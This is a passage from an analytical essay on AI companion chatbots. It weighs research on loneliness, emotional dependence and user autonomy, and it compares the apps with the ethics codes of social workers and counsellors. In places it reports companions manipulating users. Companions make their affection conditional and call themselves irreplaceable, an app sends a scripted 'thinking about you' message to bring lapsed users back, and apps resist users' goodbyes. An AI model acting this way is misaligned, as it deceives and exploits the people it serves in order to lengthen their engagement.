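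The group without a chatbot had an average loneliness score of roughly 35 or 36 over the week, about the same as the chatbot group's score before each day's conversation. The relief from talking to the chatbot therefore seems to have worn off by the next day, though it may still be well worth having for someone who faces a lonely evening.

To find out why companion chatbots relieve loneliness, De Freitas and colleagues gave 1,381 people one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4. The caring companion lowered loneliness by 8.7 points and a formal assistant lowered it by 2.1, while a chatbot limited to grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion made no measurable difference. People felt more heard by the companion (71 out of 100) than by the assistant (25), which accounted for much of the companion's advantage. Much of the comfort therefore seems to come from the same warmth that can encourage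 dependence.

People who are asked about loneliness both before and after a chat may guess what the researchers hope to find. In a final experiment, 713 people answered the questions only afterwards, and those who had talked to the companion were still 11 points less lonely than those who had used the limited chatbot. This strengthens the evidence for a short-term benefit, at least among the paid online participants in these studies, who had not sought a companion themselves.

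The benefit may compare less well with that of human contact over time. In the later working paper, De Freitas describes a trial in which a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than a highly supportive chatbot did. This may be because a stranger can become a friend and introduce the participant to others.

### What student users of Replika reported

Some users say a companion has done much more than improve their mood. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month. On a standard scale, 90% of them were lonely, compared with about 53% of US students in earlier research. Yet 90% also felt they had medium or high support from others, so many were not isolated in the ordinary sense.

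Half of the students described Replika as a friend or companion that was always available, didn't judge them or was good to talk to. About 18% described benefits like those of therapy, and 24% reported positive changes in how they acted or thought. Thirty students, or 3%, said without being asked that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. More than a third of the sample reported no benefit.

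The survey also provides some evidence against the fear that AI companions displace human relationships. Among the 976 students who didn't credit Replika with preventing a suicide attempt, 23% said it had stimulated their relationships with other people, 8% said it had displaced those relationships, and 69% reported neither.

These are users' own explanations, and the survey had no comparison group. Someone who felt better after a bad term may credit Replika when a new flatmate or the end of exams made the difference. The researchers invited only people who had kept using the app for more than a month, which left out many who had found it useless or upsetting. A survey also could not include the users whose deaths families have since blamed on chatbots in lawsuits.

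The results may not apply to today's apps either. The students answered in late 2021, when Replika combined a language model with scripts, some written by clinical psychologists, and referred users who mentioned suicide or abuse to crisis services. The thirty accounts are a good reason to take the possible benefits seriously and to be careful about withdrawing a companion suddenly, but they don't show how often companions prevent suicide.

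### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 28-day ChatGPT trial of 981 people that *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* relies on. The team, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

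By the end of the month, participants were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less on average. The trial had no comparison group that went without ChatGPT, so both changes could be due to the time of year.

The results for heavy use were more worrying. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier scores. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone whose relationship ended in the second week might feel lonelier, go out less and talk to ChatGPT more. Adjusting for their loneliness on the first day wouldn't account for that.

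Even the heaviest users in the trial would count as light users of many companion apps. Participants spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, and nobody averaged more than 28 minutes. Active users of Character.AI spent about two hours a day on it, according to its chief executive. In addition, 71.5% of the trial's participants had never used a companion chatbot. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion all evening.

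The comparison between text and voice suggests that engaging design does not always lead to dependence. People using the expressive voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, 42% longer than those using text. But among people who talked for the same amount of time, Fang and colleagues found that those using the expressive voice were less lonely and less dependent than those using text. These advantages faded with heavier use.

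Comparing people with equal usage time weakens the evidence because the voice affected how long they talked. Someone who spent six minutes a day typing may have been unusually keen, while six minutes was ordinary for someone with the expressive voice. The two people could differ in ways that random assignment would otherwise have balanced. Even so, the results give reason to doubt that every feature that lengthens conversations also makes people more dependent.

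Conversation topics also had mixed effects. At equal lengths of use, people who discussed personal matters were slightly lonelier but less dependent on ChatGPT than those who talked about anything they liked.

#### Giving up AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) tested what happens when people stop using AI assistants, a comparison the ChatGPT trial lacked. The researchers recruited 2,895 people who were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week, then randomly assigned them to abstain or carry on as usual. A browser extension blocked 36 common AI services for the abstaining group. The study found that abstaining made people less lonely and increased their contact with others.

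This is stronger evidence that AI use can reduce human contact than a link between heavy use and loneliness, because participants were assigned at random to stop. But they gave up AI for every purpose, including work, so some may have asked colleagues for help instead. That would increase human contact without showing that AI had been replacing friends. The experiment also excluded anyone who wouldn't stop for $40 a week, probably including many of the people most attached to a chatbot.

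### Whether AI support changes whom people turn to

Even if a month of conversation has little effect on loneliness, it may change where people look for help next time. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, using new experiments and further data from the ChatGPT trial.

In two of the experiments, people recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation, so some people got the partner they hadn't chosen. The analysis covered 944 people.

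People who chose the AI and got it rated the conversation highest for empathy, enjoyment and satisfaction. Among people who wanted a human, those who got the AI were slightly more satisfied than those who got a human, but they didn't find the conversation more empathetic or enjoyable. A language model rated the AI's replies as similarly empathetic whether or not people had chosen it, so the difference seems to lie in how people received the replies. This helps to explain why studies of existing users, who have chosen a companion, report more favourable results than studies that assign one to everybody.

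Afterwards, 70.1% of people who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger in future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues emphasise that the AI attracted people whatever their first choice. Their own counts suggest a different emphasis:

| Partner in the conversation | Chose AI before | Chose AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% |
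| Human stranger | 62.2% | 45.5% |

Talking to the AI barely changed the overall share of people who preferred it, while talking to a stranger shifted many people's preferences towards human company. Some people who had first wanted a human preferred the AI after talking to it, but others switched the other way. People in both groups found their partner less judgemental than they had expected, and the difference was larger for those who talked to a human. A companion may therefore affect people's preferences partly by giving them fewer chances to find that other people are less judgemental than they expect.

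The ChatGPT trial provides better evidence that AI itself can shift preferences. At the start and end of the month, participants answered separate questions about whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI and with a human, so they could say yes to both.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, start to end | Would choose a human, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% to 43.2% | 82.6% to 72.3% |
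| Anything | 24.9% to 34.4% | 80.5% to 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% to 19.0% | 83.1% to 81.6% |

The shift occurred almost entirely among people whose conversations could become personal. Familiarity alone is unlikely to explain it, because people who discussed impersonal topics had just as much time to get used to ChatGPT.

The three groups differed at the start, probably by more than chance would usually produce in groups this large. Fewer than two in five of the 2,539 people who enrolled were included in the final analysis, so uneven drop-out may have distorted the comparison. The researchers adjusted for people's starting preferences, but this may not have fully corrected the problem.

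*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* warns that such shifts could build up until people invest less in their relationships. The trial doesn't establish that this happens, because it didn't track whom participants actually confided in. Even in the group that discussed personal topics, 72% would still have chosen a human at the end. People can also become willing to turn to a chatbot without ruling out any of their friends.

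### Use over months and years

Researchers can't easily assign someone an AI companion for a year, so studies of long-term use mostly have to compare people who chose one with people who didn't. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) used social media posts to compare how companion users and three other groups changed over time. It estimated that companion use increased expressions of loneliness by 63% to 106%, depending on the comparison group.

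These large figures come mainly from changes in the other groups. On the study's measure, loneliness in the companion users' posts rose by 0.03, while it fell by 0.30 to 0.47 in the others. Companion use may have prevented a similar fall, or the groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't see. For example, some users may have downloaded the app after a recent bereavement.

#### A year with Character.AI

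The Stanford-led study by Zhang and colleagues, which surveyed Character.AI users twice about a year apart, also measured well-being. Both surveys asked about life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, belonging and support from others, and the researchers combined the answers into a single score.

How intensively people used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their well-being a year later, once the researchers accounted for their later use and earlier well-being. The estimate was −0.03 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.06. The study instead found an indirect link, which it calculated by multiplying two associations. Each extra standard deviation of use at the start went with 0.42 more use a year later, and each extra standard deviation of later use went with 0.08 lower well-being:

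0.42 × (−0.08) ≈ −0.03.

The coefficient for intensity was very small, at about −0.03, equivalent to about 0.04 of a point on the seven-point scale. The coefficients for companionship and self-disclosure were −0.02. Excluding the 108 people who had stopped using chatbots doubled the coefficient for intensity to −0.06, which is still small. Well-being in the first survey predicted well-being in the second much more strongly, with a coefficient of about 0.75.

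The study's title attributes the lower well-being to less human contact, and the researchers estimated this link in the same way. More intensive chatbot use at follow-up was associated with less time spent with people in person (−0.17), and more time with people was associated with higher well-being (0.14). The product of these two estimates is −0.02.

The second calculation cannot establish that chatbots displaced human contact, because the researchers measured human contact only in the follow-up survey. They asked one question about it, covering the past week, alongside questions about current chatbot use and well-being. A user might report little human contact, heavy chatbot use and low well-being because talking to a character left her less time for friends, or because her friends had moved away, leaving her unhappy and with more time for the app.

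Even the link between later use and lower well-being is based on answers that people gave at the same time. To test how much this mattered, the researchers simulated how people might have used chatbots between the surveys. The link stayed negative but weakened as the simulated use got closer to people's original use, as would be expected if unhappiness also leads people to use chatbots more.

Drop-out adds to the uncertainty. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants returned. The others were lost mostly because they had left the website where they were recruited. Heavy users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for the differences they could measure, but if contented heavy users were especially likely to drop out, the remaining sample would make heavy use look worse than it is.

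The results could reflect a small harm, unhappy people using companions more, or some of each. They are evidence against Character.AI making its typical user much less happy over a year. But an average this close to zero could still include serious harm to a few users and benefits to others.

#### Feeling connected and being less lonely

People can feel close to a companion without becoming less lonely in general. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) sorted 467 people who used AI socially into five groups, from those who treated it mainly as a tool to those who felt an intimate bond. People with closer bonds felt much more connected and cared for in the relationship, but the groups differed only slightly in overall loneliness. The study surveyed people only once, so it can't show whether the bond reduced their loneliness.

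Studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how lonely they felt just after a warm conversation. Surveys of long-term users measure how people feel about their lives, which depends much more on whether anyone calls them or notices when they are ill. A companion can ease loneliness just after a conversation without changing how people feel about their lives. Similarly, the UK trials by Kirk and colleagues found that people enjoyed warm chatbots more but were no less lonely after a month.

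#### Chatbots that send people back to people

Displacement also depends on what the chatbot talks about. *Human 2.0?* (Vannoy, Cadieux and Lyubomirsky, 2026), a review of research on AI and well-being, describes an experiment in which students discussed either rewarding social interactions or a breathing exercise with an AI agent. Those who discussed social interactions reported more contact with people the next day and responded faster in a conversation with a stranger two days later. In another study, a chatbot called Sunny prompted people to send appreciative messages to their friends for ten days, and its users reported higher well-being and self-esteem than a control group.

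Both chatbots had a social purpose that a companion app may lack. A company paid by the hour of conversation has little reason to suggest that a user call a friend, although one that relies on long subscriptions might benefit if its users feel better. The experiments were short, so it is unclear whether people would keep following such suggestions after a few weeks.

### What a decisive trial would need

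The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment supported by governments, also describes the evidence on companions as mixed. Vannoy and colleagues similarly found signs of temporary support and connection, but inconsistent results that depend on how people use AI and what researchers compare it with. More surveys of existing users would probably add to the disagreement, because they can't separate a companion's effects from the reasons people chose it.

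A better trial would start with people who already want an AI companion. Researchers could randomly give some of them access immediately and ask others to wait, which would preserve the choice that Shi and colleagues found important. A third group could receive regular contact with a human peer. Guingrich and Graziano compared Replika with word games, which tests whether a companion is better than another pastime, but comparing it with a peer would test whether it is a good substitute for human company.

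The trial would have to last at least a year and measure human contact before it began and every month after that. If contact fell before well-being did, and only among people with the companion, displacement would be a much more convincing explanation. Researchers should also ask about loneliness both just after a chat and at random times of day, and keep following people who stop using the app.

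A trial would need about 1,570 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between them. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.03, the size of the indirect link in the Character.AI study, it would need about 17,400 per group. Detecting effects on the loneliest users would require even larger samples, unless researchers recruited those users specifically.

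Most universities can't recruit this many participants, but a company whose app has millions of users could. The company could also test the effects of its own incentives by randomly giving some users a model trained to lengthen conversations and others a model without that training. It would then have to publish how users' friendships and well-being changed over the year, along with how long they talked to the model.

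## When dependence reduces a person's autonomy

Someone could be no lonelier after a year of using a companion app and still have less control over their own life. Autonomy means governing one's life by reasons and values one accepts on reflection, and critics of companion apps often argue that dependence takes it away. Whether they are right depends partly on what they mean by autonomy, because philosophers and psychologists use the word in several ways.

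### Three ideas of autonomy

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that having desires about their own desires sets people apart. According to course notes from Pomona College, a first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as open an app, and a second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to move you to act. Suppose Tom wants to open his companion app at midnight but also wants to sleep, and he wants to act on the desire to sleep. If he opens the app anyway, he resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who feels that the force moving him is not his own. A willing addict has the same craving but is delighted with it. Frankfurt thought the willing addict takes the drug of his own free will, even though the craving would persist if he changed his mind.

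Gerald Dworkin, another philosopher, also thought that autonomous people identify with what motivates them. But *The Concept of Autonomy* (Dworkin, 1981) adds that no influence may make the process of identification "in some way alien to the individual" (quoted in Vice, 1999, *Personal Autonomy*). If a hypnotist made Tom love his midnight chats, Tom would resemble the willing addict, but he would not meet Dworkin's condition for autonomy.

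Relational accounts of autonomy start from the fact that people work out what they want with the help of others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), some of these accounts hold that relationships help people learn to govern themselves, while others treat certain relationships as part of self-government itself. Several emphasise self-trust. If a man mocks every decision his wife makes, she may stop trusting her own judgement even though he never forbids her anything.

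Technology can also support autonomy. Christman (2025), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, describes Anderson's idea that people need "scaffolding" for autonomy, which can include buildings and devices as well as other people. A companion that helps a shy man rehearse asking his boss for different hours might be scaffolding. According to *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), a well-designed companion could strengthen a user's capacity for self-governance, although dependence on one might weaken it.

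The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan argue in their self-determination theory that lasting well-being depends on meeting three psychological needs: autonomy, competence (feeling capable) and relatedness (feeling connected to others). Weng, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Too much, too little, or just right?*, quote a description of autonomy as people's efforts to experience themselves "as the origin of their behavior". Researchers usually measure autonomy by asking people how free they feel.

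People can feel free while someone else is influencing their choices. In the experiment described in *The Benefits of Prosociality towards AI Agents* (2025), people who helped an AI agent were in a better mood and less lonely afterward if the task met their need for autonomy than if it didn't. A developer could apply this by making responses to a companion's pleas for attention feel freely chosen, without giving users any more control over the companion. Felt autonomy can also accompany dependence, as it did in the Chinese survey by Liu, Shih and colleagues. A high score for felt autonomy is therefore a good sign for a user's well-being, but it doesn't establish that the user is in control.

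### Needing help and directing one's own life

None of these ideas requires people to manage alone. *Lost in translation?* (Hartmann, Primc and Rubeis, 2022) reviewed 255 technical papers on AI systems that help older, disabled or chronically ill people live at home. Independence was an explicit goal in 134 of them, and engineers often used the word to mean autonomy or self-determination.

Hartmann and colleagues argue that a person can have autonomy without independence, and vice versa. Someone who needs help to wash and dress can still decide where to live and how to spend the day. Someone else may live alone without a carer but keep to a rigid routine because any unusual behaviour could make a monitoring system alert an emergency contact. Experts in focus groups for *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) also recommended separating the two concepts.

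Hours of use are a poor guide to autonomy because they measure only how much someone relies on a companion app. A woman with chronic fatigue might talk to one for four hours a day and have more control over her life because it helps her decide how to use her limited energy. A man who uses one for 20 minutes a day may have less control over his if he leaves family dinners early to avoid its complaints.

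A loss of autonomy can also be limited to one part of life. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of addicted smokers, who may be powerless over their smoking but autonomous in general. Most people who depend on a companion app are probably in a similar position. The loss becomes more serious if their dependence starts to determine when they sleep or whether they see their friends.

### The argument that companion apps reduce autonomy

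The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A companion app shapes the user's desire to return.
2. This shaping serves the company.
3. The user doesn't know about it or can't easily resist it.
4. Desires formed in this way are less the user's own.
5. So the app reduces the user's autonomy.

#### Every relationship changes what people want

Good evidence supports the first premise, including the UK trial in which warm chatbots left people more interested in future AI companionship than cold ones did. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) criticises developers for assuming that people's preferences are fixed before they start talking to an AI. It quotes a blogger who fell in love with a chatbot without expecting or wanting to: "I never thought I could be so easily emotionally hijacked."

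But friends also change what we want. Someone who joins a choir to please a friend may end up loving it, and we wouldn't say the friend had taken away their autonomy. *Autonomy, ethical*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that nobody would have autonomy if it meant creating one's desires from nothing. Autonomy requires only that people can assess their desires critically.

This objection shows that shaping a desire isn't enough to reduce autonomy. But companion apps may still reduce it, as some human relationships do. Chen and Hiniker found companions that described the relationship as irreplaceable and made their love conditional on how much the user put into it. If a human partner behaved like this, we would call it controlling. The singer can consider whether choir practice is worth a weekly evening, and a good friend will accept the answer. A user who expects to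 lose a companion's love by taking a night off is much less free to consider whether the time is well spent.

#### Helpers earn money too

Companion app companies earn more when users come back, as do therapists and piano teachers. A company's profit doesn't make a desire any less the user's own, just as readers' love of novels is still theirs when publishers make money from it.

A person could also become dependent on a companion and lose autonomy even if nobody profited from it. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) describes people who build or modify their own companions and so make decisions that a company would otherwise make. One person relied on an informal agreement that the companion would consult them before acting, which worked only as long as the companion kept to it.

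The second premise is therefore unnecessary for the conclusion, but it helps explain why the shaping might continue after it stops helping the user. Chai's reward model gave higher scores to replies that kept people talking, whether or not the extra conversation helped them. A therapist paid by the hour has a similar incentive, but also owes professional duties to the client and can lose the right to practise. The premise would be more useful if it stated that the shaping follows the company's interests even when they conflict with the user's.

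#### Many users know what the app is

Many companion users understand that they are talking to software. Roberts, a philosopher quoted by Neuroscience News, thinks people pretend that AI characters are trusted companions while knowing that little is morally at stake. Users can also be aware of the company behind the character. When ChatGPT switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5, participants in *Large Language Lovers* (2026) felt almost as though the company were "silencing" their companions.

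But people can know all this and still not know why a companion sent a particular message. Even researchers who audit the apps usually can't tell. *A Life of Its Own* argues that the central question is who decides what a companion may do and whether anyone can see and enforce those decisions. It treats this as more important than whether users know the companion is an AI.

Knowledge doesn't always protect people, either. Kirk and colleagues retell the story of ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist. The secretary of its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, had watched him work on it for months and knew it was only a program, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes a similar tension in people who know that a chatbot is programmed but still attribute intentions to it. In the e-book experiment by Salvi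 and colleagues, warnings had no clear effect on what people chose.

The third premise is still false for many users. Most people in the Replika trial, for example, stopped using the app once the trial ended. Someone who can easily stop using an app isn't a good example of lost autonomy, however little they know about reward models. The premise applies to a minority of unknown size.

#### Some users endorse the attachment

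Suppose someone understands how companion apps work, thinks carefully and decides that they love their companion and want to continue. On the strictest version of Frankfurt's view, that person is autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains that such accounts count an addict as autonomous if the addict has no objection to the addiction. How the craving, or the approval of it, came about makes no difference.

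One problem with this view is that whatever shaped the desire may also have shaped the person's opinion of it. For example, a woman might ask her companion whether she spends too much time with it, and it might reply that people who worry about her are just jealous. If she then decides that she is happy with her habits, she may be repeating what the app told her. Asking whether she endorses that judgment won't help, because the companion could have influenced her answer to that too, and the same problem would arise with every further question of this kind.

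Some philosophers, including John Christman and Alfred Mele, judge whether a desire is autonomous partly by how the person came to have it. They require that the person's reflection be free from certain distortions and have an acceptable history. One way to apply this to companion apps is to explain to users how the app encouraged their desire to return, let them spend time away from it, and then ask whether they still accept the desire.

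Passing such a test might not be enough for autonomy. Vice argues that someone can meet both of Dworkin's conditions and still clearly lack it. Some philosophers therefore add requirements about what a person values, for example that a woman must recognise that she is her husband's equal. These requirements address the worry that oppression can teach people to approve of it, but they also risk denying autonomy to anyone whose way of life the philosopher dislikes. A critic who finds it ridiculous to love a chatbot could declare that nobody can choose it autonomously. Asking informed users whether they still accept the desire avoids this problem, because it leaves the judgment to them.

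The fourth premise is too broad, because a desire that begins in a companion app can become fully the user's own. It is less the user's own if it moves them to act against their considered judgement, or if they would reject it once they understood how it formed. This supports the narrower conclusion that companion apps reduce the autonomy of users in whom they produce either kind of desire.

### Three users

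Arthur, a widower, has talked to the same companion every evening for two years. He knows that the company wants to keep his subscription and that it trains its model on what keeps people talking. He once spent a month without the app, found his evenings duller and came back. He relies on his companion and would miss it badly, but he has considered the reasons against using it and could act on them. The argument gives no reason to think he has lost autonomy.

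The user's autonomy would be less secure if he had never tried to stop using the companion. He might then be like Frankfurt's willing addict, who is content with his desire for the drug but would still act on it if he changed his mind. Frankfurt argues that the willing addict acts freely but does not have a free will. Such a user has no complaint now, but he may discover that he can't stop when the companion is no longer good for him.

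Tom, who wants to sleep but keeps opening the app, has lost some autonomy on almost any account, because he is acting against his own judgement. This is true even if the company neither deceived him nor meant to make him dependent. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) divide autonomy into authenticity, which means having values and motives of one's own, and agency, the ability and freedom to act on one's choices. Tom's values are his own, but he lacks the agency to act on them.

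Regret isn't always a reliable sign of what a person values, however. Suppose Tom's evenings with the companion do him good and he wants to quit only because his brothers laugh at him. His wish to stop may then owe more to their ridicule than to his own values. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that second-order judgements, like ordinary desires, can result from pressure or self-deception. Someone who wanted to help Tom should ask what he regrets and why before assuming that his regret reflects his own values.

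Ines loves her companion partly because it writes "I've been thinking about you" when she has been away. She thinks something in their conversations prompted the message. But the company sends it to everyone who hasn't opened the app for a day, because tests showed that it brings people back. If she knew, she would feel used and cancel.

Ines approves of her attachment, but what she approves of doesn't exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on personal autonomy, someone who authorises an action only because they mistake it for a different one has, in a sense, not authorised what they actually do. Ines agreed to answer a companion that had responded to her, but she is answering an automated marketing message. In Bengio and colleagues' terms, she has the agency to leave, but her motive for staying lacks authenticity.

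Marchegiani (2024), in *Undisclosed Conversational AIs*, argues that a chatbot threatens users' autonomy if they don't know that it is an AI. Ines knows that her companion is an AI, so her case extends the worry to why it behaves as it does. Tamir (2025), in *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots*, explains that deception can violate people's autonomy by depriving them of true information on which to base their choices. Tamir also describes a case for benign deception when the designers mean well and the person is better off. That might justify the message as a kindness to Ines, but it wouldn't show that she had freely chosen to receive it.

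A missing fact reduces Ines's autonomy only if it bears on her reasons for staying. Nobody knows everything about why their friends are kind to them, and few people would leave a companion on learning which chips it runs on. The way a company chooses its messages may also be irrelevant to many users' reasons for staying. In the e-book experiment, few people changed their minds about their book on learning that it was sponsored, though people may care more about hidden motives in a relationship. A company could test whether this information matters to its users by telling a random half of them how it decides when to send affectionate messages, then comparing how many in each half stayed.

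### Whether protecting users is paternalistic

Defenders of companion apps can also appeal to autonomy to object to paternalism, which means interfering with what people do or know, against their will, for their own good. If self-government matters, adults should be free to choose an artificial relationship, including one that others find sad or foolish. Some may have good reasons, such as a history of violent partners or an illness that makes seeing people exhausting, while others may just prefer it.

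This is a serious objection to taking Arthur's companion away. The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that overriding an adult's choice for their own good shows a lack of respect if they can still reflect and decide, even when outside pressures have limited their ability to choose. The interference might be justified despite that lack of respect. Others, such as the philosopher Sarah Conly, give less weight to individual choice because human reasoning is so often biased.

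The objection is much weaker for Tom and Ines. Helping Tom keep to a bedtime he has set himself doesn't override his will, because he wants the help. Telling Ines where the message came from gives her a reason she can weigh for herself. Neither has to give up the relationship. A company would also find it hard to object on their behalf to removing a manipulative message, since few users ask for such messages.

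Some companion users accept protective limits. In interviews for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), one participant supported age limits, arguing that adults, unlike children, can recognise when a conversation becomes inappropriate and steer away. Another accepted intervention over suicide but not safeguards that "neuter the personality of the AI". A third suspected that "benevolent paternalism" was an excuse for cutting costs. That suspicion is reasonable, because a company can save money by withdrawing an expensive model and describe the change as protecting users, but the interview isn't evidence of the company's motives.

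Poorly designed protections against dependence can also reduce autonomy. In April 2026, Chinese state agencies issued rules that forbid companion services from inducing emotional dependence. Several major providers then restricted or retired companions that users had created, while other providers made adjustments and kept operating. In *When AI Companions Disappear*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 89 posts on the social network RedNote and more than 3,400 comments and replies. Users disputed how others defined a risky relationship and questioned whether the restrictions were proportionate. Some found that saving their old conversations didn't bring back the companion they knew. People who post about a loss aren't typical of all users, but those who wanted to keep their companions lost control over a relationship that mattered to them.

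A restriction that applies to everyone can also affect many people for each one it protects. Bengio and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment. Making ChatGPT colder towards everyone would affect about 670 people for each person with those signs, and some of those affected would be like Arthur. The share is probably higher on companion apps, where people come for a relationship, so a restriction there could affect far fewer people for each one it protects.

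*Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how AI could help people flourish, asks when a system may resist what a user wants now for the sake of their long-term good, and who has the standing to define that good. A company that makes AI companions is a poor candidate because it profits from some definitions and not others. Users have a better claim, provided they know how the companion works and can leave.

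Some critics would still object to Arthur's choice because they think a relationship with a machine is bad for him whether or not he wants it. Tamir cites Sparrow and Sparrow, who argue that we have a duty "to see the world as it is" and that illusions are unlikely to serve our well-being. They may be right, but this is a view about what makes a life go well, and Arthur can understand it and reasonably disagree.

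## Client self-determination in the helping professions

Social workers, counsellors and psychologists often have to decide how far to respect a choice that they think is bad for the client. Most work under a norm called client self-determination, by which clients set their own goals and make their own decisions with the helper's support. Critics can compare companion apps against this norm, and it also guides practitioners whose clients have grown attached to a companion.

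### Where the norm comes from

In the early twentieth century, American caseworkers often decided for themselves what their clients needed. Language barriers made it hard to ask them, and the caseworkers generally supplied basics such as food and shelter. Writers on social work already valued "client freedom", but caseworkers struggled to apply it, especially as the profession borrowed more from psychiatry and its medical way of thinking.

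Felix Biestek, a Jesuit priest who taught social work in Chicago, gave client self-determination its best-known statement in his book *The Casework Relationship* (1957). He made it one of seven principles and argued that clients have a right and a need to make their own choices. A caseworker should help clients see their problem clearly and tell them what help exists. Taking over the problem, manipulating the client or pressing them into a decision would violate the principle.

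Biestek also limited the right to self-determination according to the client's capacity to decide, law and morality, and the agency's purpose. A client couldn't, for example, insist that an adoption agency lend him money. Social workers soon disagreed about how much weight to give the principle. In 1960, Saul Bernstein asked in the title of an article whether self-determination was "king or citizen in the realm of values". *A letter to the late Felix Biestek* revisits his seven principles in light of the profession's present struggles.

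### What the codes require now

*Social Workers' Ethical Responsibilities to Clients*, part of the National Association of Social Workers' code, requires US social workers to respect and promote clients' right to self-determination and help them "identify and clarify their goals". The second duty matters as much as the first, because a social worker who simply agrees with whatever a client wants hasn't helped the client work out what that is.

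Social work's two main international bodies, IFSW for social workers and IASSW for schools of social work, once stated the right to self-determination more strongly. IFSW and IASSW (2004) asked social workers to respect people's choices "irrespective of their values and life choices", as long as these didn't threaten the rights of others. Self-determination is still one of nine principles in IASSW's *Global Social Work Statement of Ethical Principles* (2024), along with participation, privacy and the use of technology.

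The American Counseling Association's *ACA Code of Ethics* (2014) lists autonomy first among its ethical principles and defines it as "fostering the right to control the direction of one's life". Under the code, counsellors draw up a plan with each client, review it regularly and avoid imposing their own values.

The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) includes respect for self-determination among its general principles, which are ideals the association can't enforce, but its rules on exploitative relationships and on ending therapy are enforceable. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy's *Termination and Abandonment* explains that the rules on ending therapy require psychologists to stop when the client isn't benefiting, is unlikely to benefit or is likely to be harmed by continuing.

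Several of these codes are changing. The American Association for Marriage and Family Therapy's new code took effect on 1 January 2026 (AAMFT, 2026). The American Psychological Association's revision was still a draft in August 2026, when task force members discussed it at a session listed in *Ethics Committee Presents*. The American Counseling Association planned to publish its final text in autumn 2026, according to a notice on its *ACA Code of Ethics* page (2026).

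The upcoming changes to the American Counseling Association (ACA) code of ethics are unlikely to weaken the norm of client self-determination. In *Understanding the Upcoming Changes to the ACA Code of Ethics* (2026), an article from NBCC, the US board that certifies counsellors, the ACA's Lynn Linde stresses that the core values and principles will stay the same. The ACA intends to shorten the code and cover artificial intelligence in separate guidelines, which it can update more quickly.

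### When a practitioner may override a client

Social workers may limit a client's self-determination when, in their professional judgement, the client's actions pose a "serious, foreseeable, and imminent risk" to the client or someone else.

Suppose a man tells his social worker that he will take an overdose tonight because a company has deleted his AI companion. The danger is serious, foreseeable and imminent, so she may call for help against his wishes. Another client is gradually losing touch with his friends because he prefers his AI companion's company. This could seriously harm him, and she may well foresee it, but the harm isn't imminent. She can tell him she is worried, but she may not make the decision for him.

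The counsellors' 2014 code has a related exception to confidentiality. Counsellors may break a confidence to protect a client or another identified person from "serious and foreseeable harm", even if the harm is not imminent, but they should reveal only what is essential. The exception lets them warn someone but doesn't give them authority over the client's other decisions.

The exception leaves some cases unsettled. The New Social Worker points out that NASW's standard on self-determination doesn't specifically address clients whom a court or agency has sent for help. Under the counsellors' code, such clients may still refuse, and the counsellor explains the possible consequences. Children and adults who can't give consent have less say. Counsellors seek their agreement and include them in decisions where appropriate, but must also consider the rights of parents or guardians. A practitioner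 would therefore handle a 14-year-old's use of an AI companion differently from an adult's.

### Professionals and companion apps compared

The duties in this table come from the NASW and American Counseling Association codes. The last column draws on the audits, company papers and court records discussed in earlier sections.

| Question | What a professional owes | What companion apps or their makers have done |
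|---|---|---|
| Whose goals guide the work? | Helper and client agree on a plan and review it | Chai chose replies that would keep people talking; Meta trains its characters to increase engagement |
| Who profits from its length? | The helper may, but must put the client's interests first and disclose conflicts | Companies earn from subscriptions, advertising and purchases; Replika shows the companion on its subscription screens |
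| What may the helper ask? | Only for private information that serves the work | Some entries in Replika's "diary" seem to prompt users to reveal more |
| How does it end? | When the client no longer needs it or no longer benefits, with help to find other support | Five of six apps resisted some goodbyes, in 13.5% to 59% of replies; four of five apps didn't make it clear how to unsubscribe |
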